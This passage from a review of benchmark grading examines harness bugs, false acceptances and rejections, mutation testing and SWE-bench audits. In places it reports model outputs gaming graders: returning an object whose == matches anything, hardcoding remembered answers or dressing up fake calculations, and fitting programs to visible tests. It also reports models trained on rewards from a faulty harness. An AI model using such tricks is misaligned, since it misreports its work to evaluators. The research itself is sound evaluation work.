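| Undisclosed resource figures | 0% | 94.1% |
| Reproducibility value of unstated form | 1.2% | 92.9% |

On the second topic, GPT-6 Astra moved from last to first among the leading commercial models. No program in either topic went from pass to fail. A third topic also had undisclosed checks, but removing them made little difference. Even without them, no model scored above 13.3% on the topic's 12 tasks with consistent data, so most of the failures there had other causes.

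### Finding the answer in the output

The harness must find the answer in the output before it can compare it. Wu and colleagues instruct the model to print the final number, and their harness reads the value from the captured text. The rule for extracting the value must be exact. If a program prints "2 customers ordered in month 3", a harness that takes the first number gets 2, one that takes the last gets 3, and one that requires a number on its own rejects the answer. Accepting any matching number in the text would be worse, because a program could pass by printing every number from 1 to 100.

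When the answer is a function, the harness usually calls it by name, so the prompt has to include that name. The MBPP prompts in Fetanat's experiments left it out, and most failures occurred because the tests could not find the function.

### Faults in the harness

A harness is a program too, and its bugs can affect every score. Fetanat checked the code-grading harness after completing a first analysis and found four faults. The simplest involved HumanEval, which supplies its tests inside a function called `check`. For the problem about adding the odd numbers in even positions, a shortened version looks like this:

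```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([5, 8, 7, 1]) == 12

check(solution)
```

The first two lines only define the test, and the last line runs it. Fetanat's harness never called `check`, so a wrong function could pass as long as it loaded without an error.

The tests for another benchmark, APPS, had a similar fault. They were stored in the file as text that Python never executed. Six analysis scripts also counted a program as correct if it received more than half of the partial credit. The fourth fault let the model's program control the comparison. A Python object can define what `==` means for itself, so a program could return an object that is equal to anything it is compared with.

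All four faults could only raise scores. Fetanat withheld corrected scores for the models that the study trained further, because the available regrading was done before another change to the harness. Fetanat also dropped three models trained with rewards from the faulty harness, because it had rewarded them for programs that did not work.

For the untrained models, Fetanat used a repaired harness that gives credit only if a success message appears after the tests. If the tests never run, no message appears and the program fails. The harness passed all the reference programs and rejected every deliberately failing program that Fetanat submitted.

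Seefried and colleagues found related faults in the current grading software for QuanBench-117. The benchmark's test scripts define their tests in classes, but the software executes the scripts without running those tests, so a deliberately wrong program passed. The software also runs the reference code in the same workspace as the model's program, so an empty program can pass because the test uses the reference function instead. A correct program can also fail before it runs if the reference code needs a library that is not installed.

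No model solved 17 of the 117 tasks, and for each of these the most common failure came from a library that the benchmark's own code tried to load. The highest possible score was therefore 100 tasks, or 85.5%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place just below that limit, at 84.6%. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, scored 77.6%, but only 11.8% on QuanBench-44, whose test scripts have a different structure. These results are what one would expect if the 117-task benchmark's harness mostly checked whether programs loaded.

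This evidence is not proof, because Seefried and colleagues did not keep a fixed copy of the software used for the earlier grades. However, they found at least one false acceptance among the recorded results, a circuit by Claude Opus 4.6 that does not perform the required operation. They advise against treating any of the QuanBench scores as measures of ability until someone regrades the programs.

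### Testing the grader

Benchmark authors can find most of these faults by grading a few programs for which they already know the right grade:

| Program | Right grade | What a wrong grade may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The reference code | Pass | A missing library, a changed software version or a damaged expected output |
| An empty program | Fail | Tests that never run, or reference code that leaks into the test |
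| A program that always returns the same value, such as 0 or True | Fail | A loose tolerance, or an answer that is easy to guess |
| A deliberately wrong program | Fail | Tests that never run, or a comparator that ignores too much |
| A correct program by someone who has seen only what the model sees | Pass | Checks on details that the query does not mention |

An obvious first control is to run the reference code. In an audit of PowerCodeBench, Wu and colleagues reran the reference program for each of the 610 model outputs they examined, and it reproduced the expected output every time. But this control is weak by itself, because the reference code also passes if the tests never run. It also misses checks that are too strict. All 32 reference programs that Seefried and colleagues tested passed both the original and the corrected grading, because they already met the undisclosed requirements.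 Only the last control in the table would have revealed that problem.

The constant values should be chosen without looking at the expected outputs. The original orders query has only one stored output, so a program that prints 2 will always pass it, and no comparator can prevent that. Running a constant program on the whole benchmark is still useful, because its pass rate is a score that a model could get without doing any of the tasks.

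Deliberately wrong programs are most informative if each makes a mistake the comparator might miss. For a table, one program could reverse the rows, another could drop duplicates and a third could swap two columns. For a decimal number, a program could return a value that is off by the amount a plausible mistake would cause. Under BIRD's rule, the first two table programs would pass. The benchmark's developers could then change the comparator, or at least avoid queries that depend on order or duplicates.

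The controls need to run again after every change to the harness. Saving each model's programs and outputs, the grade for every item and the version of the harness also helps. Seefried and colleagues could correct their QuantumBenchEval scores without asking the models for new programs because they had saved the old ones. When they ran these again on a different platform, 5 of 1,600 results changed, too few to affect their findings. Fetanat had also used language models to judge the code but had not saved their grades for each problem. When the repaired harness excluded some problems, Fetanat could not recalculate the judges' scores for the rest.

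## How often does wrong code produce the expected output?

The original orders query has one expected output, 2, and many wrong programs also return 2. One counts the rows for March, another counts the rows for April, and a third ignores the table and prints 2. A benchmark that stores only this output accepts all three. Adding two more March orders, one from Ana and one from Dee, gives a second input on which they all fail:

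| What the program does | Output on the original four rows | Output on the six rows |
|---|---|---|
| Counts different customers in the March rows (correct) | 2 | 3 |
| Counts the March rows | 2 | 4 |
| Counts the April rows | 2 | 2 |
| Prints 2 | 2 | 2 |

In benchmarks where researchers have checked the passing code more closely, roughly 5% to 20% of it was wrong. In one audit, nearly half of the weakest model's passing code was wrong.

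### Why wrong programs match

A single input tests a program in only one situation. In *OJBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) graded models on 232 programming contest problems, which have about 32 test cases each. Every model's pass rate fell when the team used more of the test cases. Faulty test cases could also lower the scores, but the team had first checked the cases against contestants' correct programs, so most of the fall probably came from wrong programs that had passed with fewer test cases.

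The number of possible answers matters too. If a wrong program were equally likely to return any of V values, and its results on different inputs were independent, its chance of matching m expected outputs would be:

**(1/V)ᵐ**

A program that answers at random has a 50% chance of matching a true/false answer on one input and about a 0.1% chance of matching on all ten of ten inputs. If the answer is a number between 1 and 10,000, the chance is 0.01% with one input. But most wrong programs are nearly correct and fail only in particular circumstances. The program that counts March rows is right on every table in which nobody orders twice in March, so testing it on a hundred such tables would not reveal the error any more than testing it on one.

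Many errors go undetected when the test data is too sparse to include the rows that would expose them. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026), a study of SQL programs that call a language model for part of their work, gives an example in which a program left out a required DISTINCT and still passed because the database had no duplicates. Similarly, a program that doesn't exclude cancelled orders will pass if the table has none, and a program that handles ties badly will pass if there are no ties.

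### Constants in place of computation

A program can also return the right number without calculating it. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath (2026) looked for this in solutions to 992 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems with one numerical answer each. They used three inexpensive models: Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They instructed the models to write the logic that solves each problem and not to insert known answers. Eight combinations of model, coding tool and prompt produced 7,593 Java methods.

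Of these methods, 2,913 (38.4%) did not compute the value they returned. Some returned a hard-coded number, and others returned a sentence instead of a number. In one of the eight combinations, 792 methods took the problem's position in the list, did some arithmetic on it and returned the result. This looked like a calculation and gave a different answer for every problem, but it never used the problem's content, and none of the 792 answers was right.

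Code that hardcodes an answer instead of computing it can pass if the model remembers the right answer, though invented answers almost always fail. Adikari and Herath found 1,843 methods with a hardcoded answer, and 92 of those answers matched the published one. The match rate was 44.3% for the first hundred problems, which people have discussed online for years, and 0.1% from problem 401 onwards.

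The eight combinations gave 900 correct answers, and 771 of them came from methods that the researchers' software classified as real computation. The other 129, about 14%, are possible false acceptances. Some may be legitimate, because the software sorted methods by their form and could have misjudged one that passed the work to another part of the program. The study covered only inexpensive models, with one attempt per problem in each combination, so the rate may differ for stronger models. Whichever model wrote the code, a harness that checks output against one stored number cannot distinguish a remembered answer from a calculated one. Asking for a function and running it with different numbers would reject code that only returns a remembered constant.

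### An audit of matching outputs in PowerCodeBench

Wu and colleagues did the most thorough check of this kind, on PowerCodeBench, their benchmark for the electricity-grid library pandapower. Its harness compares only one number with the expected output, so a pass doesn't establish that the program loaded the right grid, made the requested changes or ran the right analysis. To check for such errors, they examined 610 outputs that had passed.

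Of these, 400 came from ten open-weight models given documentation and up to three rounds of repair, and 60 came from four commercial models given the same help. The remaining 150 came from open-weight models under a simpler method that gave them their error messages but no documentation. The team spread each sample across model sizes and types of task, then weighted the results to represent all accepted outputs, because the smallest model supplied 15% of the 400 sampled outputs but only 2% of the accepted outputs they represented.

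The team reran each program and recorded what it did. Five automatic checks looked for signs of trouble:

- Did the grid have the requested changes before the simulation ran?
- Did the program use the right kind of simulation, and did it reach a solution?
- Did the power flows balance, with voltages in a plausible range?
- Did the program read the right value from the right table?
- Did the printed number come from the simulation? To test this, the team altered the grid and checked whether the number changed.

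The checks flagged 332 of the 610 outputs. Two practising power engineers independently judged each flagged output and agreed on 313. The team settled the other 19 under rules written in advance, rerunning the programs where that could resolve the disagreement. It also examined the 278 unflagged outputs and found 14 more wrong programs. Reviewers then tried to overturn every finding that a program was wrong. A successful challenge could only lower the number of false acceptances, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

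The rules allowed programs to differ from the reference code if they analysed the same situation and reported the same quantity. A program that skipped a requested change was wrong even when the change had no effect on the answer, because the change was part of the query and omitting it could alter the result on another grid.

One program passed even though it ran the wrong calculation. The query asked for a DC power flow, a simplified calculation that has its own function in pandapower. The program instead called the function for the full AC calculation, with an option that seemed to request the DC method. Pandapower ignores that option without a warning, so the program ran the AC calculation. The two methods can give similar values, and the benchmark accepts an error of about 1%. Other programs used the wrong grid, mixed up a sign or an index, or read the wrong column.

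The team excluded 38 of the 610 outputs because the query itself did not determine one answer. For the rest, these were the estimated shares of accepted programs that had not done the requested analysis:

| Models and method | Share of accepted programs that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Open-weight, under 7 billion parameters, with assistance | 45.0% |
| Open-weight, 7–32 billion, with assistance | 21.3% |
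| Open-weight, 70–120 billion, with assistance | 18.5% |
| Llama-405B and two Qwen3 models, with assistance | 14.7% |
| **All ten open-weight models, with assistance** | **18.5%** |
| Four commercial models, with assistance | 12.7% |
| Open-weight, 7 billion or more, error messages only | 33.5% |

For the ten open-weight models together, an estimated 18.5% of matching outputs did not come from the requested analysis (95% interval: 15.1% to 22.0%). The figure for the commercial models is less certain because it is based on only 53 outputs.

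The models solved different sets of tasks under the two methods, so Wu and colleagues also sampled 170 pairs of programs in which the same model had passed the same item under both. In these pairs, 87.6% of the programs written with full assistance did the requested analysis, compared with 65.9% of those written with error messages alone. Only the fully assisted program did the requested analysis in 41 pairs, and only the other program did in four.

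This result could have gone the other way, because full assistance includes telling the model when its value is wrong, which gives it more chances to reach the expected value with wrong code. The documentation seems to have outweighed that risk by helping models choose the right functions and tables. The comparison covers only items that a model passed both with and without full assistance, so it does not measure false acceptances on items passed only with full assistance.

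The team then regraded the recorded results with a tolerance of 0.1% instead of 1%. Among the assisted open-weight outputs, the tighter tolerance rejected 40% of the false acceptances and only 1.7% of the faithful matches. The estimated share of wrong programs among those accepted fell from 18.5% to 12.0%. Few correct programs failed, probably because they ran the same simulator on the same grid and agreed to many digits. No reasonable tolerance will catch a program that skips a change that has no effect on the answer.

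Across the audited outputs, the five automatic checks caught 129 of 143 wrong programs, or 90%. They also flagged 170 correct programs, so only 43% of the flagged programs were wrong. Engineers can use such checks to decide which programs to review first, but a harness that rejected every flagged program would reject more correct programs than wrong ones.

### Two different error rates

The figure of 18.5% is the share of *accepted programs that are wrong*. It is easy to confuse with the chance that *a wrong program is accepted*, which describes the grading more directly. The assisted open-weight models passed 49.2% of the items on average after up to three repairs, so out of 1,000 final programs:

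- 492 pass, of which about 91 are wrong;
- 508 fail.

If all 508 programs that failed are wrong, there are 599 wrong programs, and the grader accepted 91 of them, so the chance that it accepts a wrong program is roughly 15%. The chance is slightly higher if some of the failed programs are correct. It would also be higher if the calculation left out programs that crashed, since these can never match the expected output.

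The share of accepted programs that are wrong depends on the model as well as the grader. Let q be the share of a model's programs that are right, and β the chance that the grader accepts a wrong one. If the grader accepts every correct program, then:

**share of accepted programs that are wrong = β(1 − q) / [q + β(1 − q)]**

With β fixed at 15%, the results for four imaginary models would be:

| Programs that are right | Score on the benchmark | Accepted programs that are wrong |
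|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.5% | 57% |
| 40% | 49.0% | 18% |
| 70% | 74.5% | 6% |
| 90% | 91.5% | 2% |

The same grader is much less reliable for a weak model, because a weak model writes more wrong programs that the grader could accept and fewer right ones. This may explain much of the difference between small and large models in the PowerCodeBench audit. False acceptances also narrow the gap between models' scores. The weakest and strongest models in the table are actually 80 points apart, but the benchmark shows a gap of 68.

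The chance that a wrong program passes, β, varies with the tasks and the mistakes. *The Stochastic Shift* reports that comparing outputs rejected 90.9% of flawed programs in one test but only 33.3% in another. These percentages are consistent with 10 of 11 programs and 1 of 3, so neither is precise. Repeated attempts make it more likely that a wrong program will pass. If each of ten wrong programs had an independent 15% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 80%. The real chance is probably lower because the same model tends to make similar mistakes.

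### Searching for data that separates two programs

A different way to find false acceptances is to search for data on which the model's program and the reference code disagree. Klopfenstein and colleagues built SpotIt to do this for SQL. It uses *bounded equivalence checking*, which tests whether two programs give the same output on every database up to a certain size. In the notation of the first section, with K as the largest number of rows allowed in each table, the question is whether:

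**same(p(x), r(x)) = 1 for every database x with at most K rows per table**

SpotIt represents the unknown contents of each table as variables instead of trying databases one at a time. It writes formulas for what each program would return and adds the condition that the two outputs must differ. A *solver*, software that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, then looks for a solution. Any solution is a database on which the programs return different outputs. If there is none, the programs agree on every database of that size, and SpotIt searches again with one more row allowed per table.

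The program that counts March rows always agrees with the reference code when the table has one row, because both return 1 if the row is for March and 0 otherwise. With two rows, the solver can set both to Ana in March, and the program then returns 2 while the reference code returns 1. The benchmark's own four rows did not reveal this difference, and the two-row example is small enough for a person to understand at a glance.

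SpotIt then runs both programs on the new data in a real database system, because its formulas simplify some features of SQL. Between 93% and 96% of the separating databases passed, depending on the system that had written the SQL, and SpotIt discarded the rest. Klopfenstein and colleagues allowed up to five rows per table, but most separating databases needed only one or two, and allowing more than three added little. Successful searches took less than four seconds on average.

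SpotIt checked programs by ten systems that BIRD's usual grading had accepted, across 1,533 items. The paper reports that accuracy dropped by 11.3% to 14.2%, while its scores for the individual systems show drops of 10.2 to 14.3 percentage points. These scores include a further step that tested each system's programs on the databases found for the other systems' programs. The ranking also changed. CSC-32B, which led under the usual grading, fell from 71.3% to 57.8% and dropped to fourth place.

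A separating database proves that two programs differ, but not which one is wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues describe two cases where this matters.

In one example, the task is to find the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference SQL is meant to exclude the two codes for normal results, "-" and "+-", with the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database treats the second code, standing alone, as false, so the condition excludes only "-". On BIRD's data, the reference code and the model's program both return 28 August 1989. SpotIt produced a database with a single patient whose result is "+-". On that database, the reference code returns the patient's birth date, while the model's program correctly returns nothing. All ten systems had written SQL that differed from the reference code, which was wrong.

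In the other case, the query is how many male patients were tested between 1995 and 1997, had a diagnosis of Behçet's disease and did not stay in hospital. One program counts examinations and the other counts each patient once. Both return 2 on BIRD's data, but their results would differ if one of these patients had two examinations. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider the query ambiguous, because a hospital might want to know its workload or its number of patients. The words "how many male patients" seem to favour counting patients, which would make counting examinations the same mistake as counting orders instead of customers.

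They then examined 50 of CSC-32B's separated programs by hand. The model was mainly at fault in 26% of the cases, and the query was ambiguous in 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the reference code was wrong. On 36 items, all ten systems passed the usual grading but disagreed with the reference code on new data. The reference code was faulty in 31 of these, the query was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two.

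Most of the drop was therefore not due to false acceptances. SpotIt showed that 207 of CSC-32B's 1,094 accepted programs, or 19%, were not equivalent to the reference code. If the model was at fault in 26% of these, about 54 accepted programs, or 5%, were wrong. Only 50 cases were examined, so the plausible range is about 3% to 7.5%. Many of the rest of the 207 may have been correct and passed only because BIRD's data did not expose the error in the reference code.

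The same caution applies to any test that adds data but keeps the old reference code. *SynSQL* (2026) generates one extra database for each item and requires the output to match the reference output on both the original database and the new one. This lowered scores on BIRD by 6% to 9%, with similar drops on Spider and Spider 2.0, and it reversed the order of two systems on Spider. Some of the programs that newly failed must have been wrong, but others may have been correct and disagreed with a faulty reference. Benchmark authors should correct the reference code before they strengthen the inputs, or the new tests may reject correct programs along with wrong ones.

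### Choosing inputs that catch mistakes

Once the reference code is correct, adding test inputs is easy, because running the code on them gives the expected outputs. These inputs have to stay hidden, because a model that can see an input and its output can adjust its program until it produces that output. In DatalogBench, Li and colleagues let two coding agents test and revise their programs on one visible example per task. The Codex agent returned about 129 programs per run that were exactly right on the visible example, but an average of 16.7 of them failed on the held-out variants. For Claude Code, 15 of about 132 failed. If the visible example had been the only test, 11% to 13% of the accepted programs would have been wrong.

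More inputs help only if they expose mistakes that the existing ones miss. *Mutation analysis* measures this without any programs from a model. Software makes many small changes to the reference code, such as deleting a condition. Each altered copy is called a *mutant*, and the inputs detect a mutant if its output differs from the expected one on at least one of them. Then:

**mutation score = mutants detected / mutants tested**

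Four mutants of the orders code illustrate the calculation:

| Change to the reference code | Output on four rows (expected: 2) | Output on six rows (expected: 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove DISTINCT | 2, missed | 4, detected |
| Replace March with April | 2, missed | 2, detected |
| Remove the condition on the month | 3, detected | 4, detected |
| Count months instead of customers | 1, detected | 1, detected |

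The original table has a mutation score of 50%, and adding the second table raises it to 100%. The author can also see from the missed mutants that the original data has no customer with two March orders and has the same number of customers in both months.

Li and colleagues created 1,521 mutants by deleting rules or parts of rules and by changing which variables had to match. With one held-out variant per task, the benchmark detected 1,246 of them, or 81.9%. With all 251 variants, it detected 1,440, or 94.7%. They then tried five other kinds of change, and the variants detected 693 of 800 mutants, or 86.6%. The lower figure shows that the detection rate depends on which kinds of mistake the researchers chose to introduce.

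Siddeeq and colleagues generated 4,008 mutants for CodeAssay, the benchmark of 185 Python tasks. The full set of tests detected 82.6% of them, and the hidden tests, which alone decide the grade, detected 74.8%. The full set ran 98.5% of the statements in the reference code, but a test can run a line without checking whether its result is right. *Coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run, is therefore a poor substitute for a mutation score.

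These scores are lower bounds on the tests' ability to detect real changes, because some mutants always produce the same output as the original code. For example, adding the condition `customer IS NOT NULL` to the orders code never changes its output, since `COUNT(DISTINCT customer)` already ignores missing names. No input can detect such an *equivalent mutant*. Neither team removed equivalent mutants from its totals, so even perfect inputs might have scored below 100%.

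A mutation score of 75% also does not mean that 25% of a model's wrong programs will pass, because models make different mistakes from a tool that deletes conditions. After the CodeAssay audit, 83 of the programs that had originally passed (about 5%) failed, though Siddeeq and colleagues had repaired the task descriptions and reference code as well as adding tests.

Researchers had already used extra inputs and altered programs to strengthen existing benchmarks. For Spider, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, generated many random databases and kept a small set that distinguished the reference SQL from slightly altered versions of it. A model's program then had to return the same result as the reference on every database in the set. Random generation works well for common mistakes, but Klopfenstein and colleagues point out that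 it can miss errors that appear only on data with a very specific structure. SpotIt uses a solver for this reason.

EvalPlus, which Liu, Xia and colleagues introduced in 2023, did the same for short Python functions. According to Siddeeq and colleagues, a language model writes some initial inputs, and software then varies them by type, for instance by changing the elements of a list. EvalPlus can then shrink the set of inputs while keeping its ability to detect mutants and known wrong programs written by models. Its tests caught plausible but wrong programs that HumanEval's original tests had accepted. It also revealed 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, affecting 11% of the problems. The extended tests cover all 164 HumanEval problems and 378 from MBPP.

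Newer work tries to make the mutants more like real mistakes. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) gives a language model the problem, the reference code and the original tests, and asks for a wrong program that still passes those tests. A mutant counts as a success if it passes the original tests but fails at least one of the stronger EvalPlus tests. Benchmark authors can then write an input that makes the mutant fail, and *SWE-ABS* (2026) automates that step for software repair tasks.

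PowerCodeBench could also use held-out variants. Its queries could ask for a function that takes a grid as input, and the harness could run that function on several versions of the grid. A program that failed to disconnect a line would then pass only if its output happened to match the expected output on every version. The versions would need to be ones where each requested change affects the output, which could be checked with mutation analysis.

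### What remains out of reach

The ideal grader would decide whether two programs give the same output on every possible input. No algorithm can do this for all pairs of programs, or even for all pairs of SQL queries (the problem is *undecidable*), so no practical method can handle every case correctly.

A bounded search misses errors that appear only on larger inputs. Suppose the task is to list the name of every customer who ordered in March, and a program lists the names correctly but stops after ten. Its output matches the reference code's on any table with at most five rows, so SpotIt's search would find no difference. The program's output would be wrong once an eleventh customer ordered that month. Some tools can prove equivalence for databases of any size, but they handle only a limited part of SQL.

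SpotIt also cannot analyse programs that use commands it cannot translate into formulas. It could analyse 94% to 97% of the accepted programs on BIRD, but only 61% of OmniSQL's and 51% of GPT-5's in a test on 135 Spider 2.0 items. About half of the unsupported programs used *window functions*, which calculate values such as ranks across a group of rows. Programs that SpotIt cannot analyse still count as passes, so its corrected scores may still be too high.

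The opposite problem is a separating database that could never occur. If the shop allowed each customer only one order a month, counting March rows would correctly count March customers. A solver without this rule would give Ana two orders and separate the programs anyway. Authors must therefore record such rules in the database or state them in the query. Asking a language model to generate the separating data is even riskier, and *The Stochastic Shift* reports that one such method rejected around 32% of correct programs.

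Even a perfect equivalence test would compare the model's program with the reference code, not with the query. If both programs contained the same mistake, their outputs would match on every table.

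## How often is correct code rejected?

False rejections are harder to count than false acceptances. A wrong program that passes is enough to show that a test is too weak, but a program that fails may simply be wrong. To find out, someone has to judge it against an informally worded request, as Aggarwal and Hu point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026). Most researchers count faulty tasks instead. In large software benchmarks, they have found faults in about a sixth to a third of tasks, and most of these faults can cause correct work to fail.

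False rejections have three main causes, each of which can affect the table of orders:

| Cause | Query | Expected output | Correct answer that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query allows several outputs, but the benchmark stores only one | Name a customer who ordered in March. | Ana | Ben |
| The answer is right but in another form | What share of the orders came in March? | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| The harness checks something that the query never states | Write a function that returns the number of different customers who ordered in March. | 2, from a function named `count_customers` | 2, from a function named `march_customers` |

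The first fault needs a clearer query or more stored outputs, and the second needs a better comparator. For the third, the authors can add the missing requirement to the query or stop checking it.

### Several outputs, or several forms of one output

FORM is a language that particle physicists use to work with very long algebraic expressions. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, tested language models on several sets of FORM tasks. In ten of the 32 tasks in one set, the model must make up a polynomial with at least four terms. Any such polynomial is acceptable, so these tasks have no single expected output. Chargeishvili had a language model grade the set against lists of requirements instead. The other 22 tasks do have a determined output, so the grader could be checked on them. Of the 38 programs by three models that it passed on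 these tasks, 36 gave the right result.

In another set of 100 tasks, 89 had reference code that printed a result, but many of the instructions did not determine that result. One asked for the coefficient of "a specific term" without naming the term. In another, the reference code multiplied the result by a symbol that the instruction never mentioned. A small model Chargeishvili had trained on FORM matched the expected output on only 16 of the 89 tasks (18.0%), although 83% of its programs for all 100 tasks ran without error. Chargeishvili treats 18.0% as a lower bound and did not count how many of the failed programs were reasonable answers. The same model matched 97.7% of outputs on 664 tasks with fully specified instructions, but those tasks also differ in other ways, so the wording doesn't explain the whole gap.

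The best general-purpose models matched only five of the 89. Part of the trained model's lead may come from having learned conventions that the instructions left out, because a similar process had produced both its training examples and the reference code. An underspecified query can therefore favour one model as well as lower every model's score.

Chargeishvili had FORM subtract the model's result from the reference result and check whether the difference simplified to zero, which avoided most rejections of results that were correct but written differently. This check accepts b·b for b², and sin(a)(1 − cos²(a)) for sin(a) − sin(a)cos²(a), both of which a text comparison would reject. It doesn't prevent rejections when the instruction leaves open which calculation to do.

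Benchmark authors can also store several acceptable answers. Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*, did this for MBPP, the set of short Python problems, and called the result MBUPP. One problem asks for a function that converts a binary number to its decimal equivalent. The original tests pass the function the number 100 and expect 4. A function that expects the text "100" is just as reasonable, but it crashes when it receives a number. MBUPP has a separate set of tests for each reading, and the rule becomes:

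**p passes if, for at least one set of tests, same(p(xⱼ), yⱼ) = 1 for every test j in that set.**

The harness ignores the function's name. To find the other ways to read each description, Uniyal and colleagues ran model-written programs and inspected the failures. When a failed program did what the description asked, they added a set of tests that it would pass, then looked for other problems with the same mismatch. Common differences included the order of the inputs, numbers stored as text, and a dictionary returned instead of a list of pairs. Some problems received 16 added sets.

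They also rewrote the descriptions, removing instructions that the tests never checked, such as "using regex". Five models then wrote 25 programs per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of the 25 passed:

| Model | Original MBPP | New descriptions only | New tests only | Both (MBUPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 65.9% | 78.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 58.2% | 63.5% | 74.5% | 84.6% |
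| GPT-3.5-turbo | 63.1% | 66.3% | 75.1% | 83.9% |
| Phi | 54.7% | 61.4% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral | 41.4% | 47.0% | 54.9% | 64.0% |

The new tests alone raised scores by 14 points on average, and both changes together raised them by 24. GPT-3.5-turbo had the highest score on the original version but came third on MBUPP.

In ordinary use, MBPP probably rejects fewer correct programs than this, because its prompts usually include the tests, which reveal the expected form. In this experiment the models saw only the description. More sets of tests also give a wrong program more ways to pass. On the other hand, a model with 25 attempts has many chances to produce the form the tests expect, so false rejections would matter more with a single attempt per problem. GPT-4-turbo's score on the original version rose from 52.4% at the lowest randomness setting to 62.0% at the highest, probably because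 more varied programs are more likely to include one in the expected form.

### Requirements that the query leaves out

A common unstated requirement is the use of specific names. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *ALIAS*, studied 111 tasks in TLA⁺, a language for describing a system's behaviour so that software can check the design for errors. One task involves a barrier, a mechanism that makes several processes wait for one another. The task description requires a type correctness condition and a barrier property, but it doesn't state that the checking software needs them to be named `TypeOK` and `BarrierProperty`. A correct answer that uses other names therefore fails.

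Of the 111 tasks, 78 required at least one name that the description never gave, and 29 required five or more. Models can guess some of these names, because 77 of the 333 hidden names follow TLA⁺ conventions, such as `TypeOK`. To measure the effect, Bisharat and colleagues replaced the names in each task with random ones, which no model could guess, and graded the answers once by name and once by behaviour. The behaviour grader tries to match the variables in the model's answer to those in the reference, then checks that the answer and the reference allow the same behaviour.

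When code was graded by name, the random names lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 28% to 18% and GPT-5's from 9% to 7%. When it was graded by behaviour, Claude's score fell by about 3 points and GPT-5's did not fall. Most of the lost credit therefore depended on names. Bisharat and colleagues also report that telling models the required names raised scores by up to 11 times on the larger benchmark these tasks come from.

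Test inputs can also contain hidden requirements. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) examines benchmarks for secure code whose tests try to register users with five-character passwords or use card numbers that fail a standard validity check. A program fails these tests if it sensibly refuses such inputs. Under these tests, giving models explicit security requirements appeared to reduce the share of programs that were both correct and secure. With more realistic test values, the requirements increased that share in one web framework and made no difference in another.

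### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

The largest body of evidence comes from SWE-bench and its successors, whose tasks differ from the tuples in most of the benchmarks above. The model receives a whole software project and a description of a fault or missing feature, and hidden tests check its changes to the code. Programmers wrote most of these tests to check one particular repair, so the tests can depend on choices that another good programmer would make differently. The error rates below may not apply to tasks that ask for a single number, because those tasks leave fewer such choices open.

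OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second audit, which covered 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every one they flagged.

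Of the 138 problems reviewed, 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow because they required specific details of the original repair. One problem is to add type information to the diagrams that a tool draws of Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution without that function fails immediately.

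In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not request. One such problem comes from a code change that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The description covers one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model often failed. Faulty problems are likely to be overrepresented among them. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set of 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

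In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and 731 public items. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, withdrew that recommendation after a similar audit. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these tasks in the software projects themselves, running tests and studying nearby code to see whether an apparently missing detail could be inferred. After several passes, a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before consulting the automated analysis.

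The agent review judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises this as about 30%. It describes four types of fault:

- The tests are too strict and require details that the prompt does not specify.
- The prompt is underspecified, leaving out requirements that the tests check and that a programmer could not reasonably infer.
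- The tests have low coverage, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- The prompt is misleading, because it points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests.

The third type, low coverage, causes false acceptances, so the 30% is not a rate of false rejection. The two reviews also differed most on this type. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, low coverage was the engineers' most common label, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

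### Repairing the tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480 (66%). It classified 247 of the 480 under faults in the grading software or its environment, such as test runs that covered far more of the project than necessary, so the total is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%. Unstated requirements affected 141 tasks (19%). In one, the instruction says to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two models followed this instruction and returned "Sample.app", but the test expects "Sample".

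Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing flagged tasks. They added missing behaviour to the instructions but did not explain how the reference solution achieved it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the new instructions. The team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This directly checks for false rejection, although other correct solutions could still fail.

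Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks in the new release, so at most 0.6% of its solutions were correct but rejected. The rate could be higher for a system that writes code differently.

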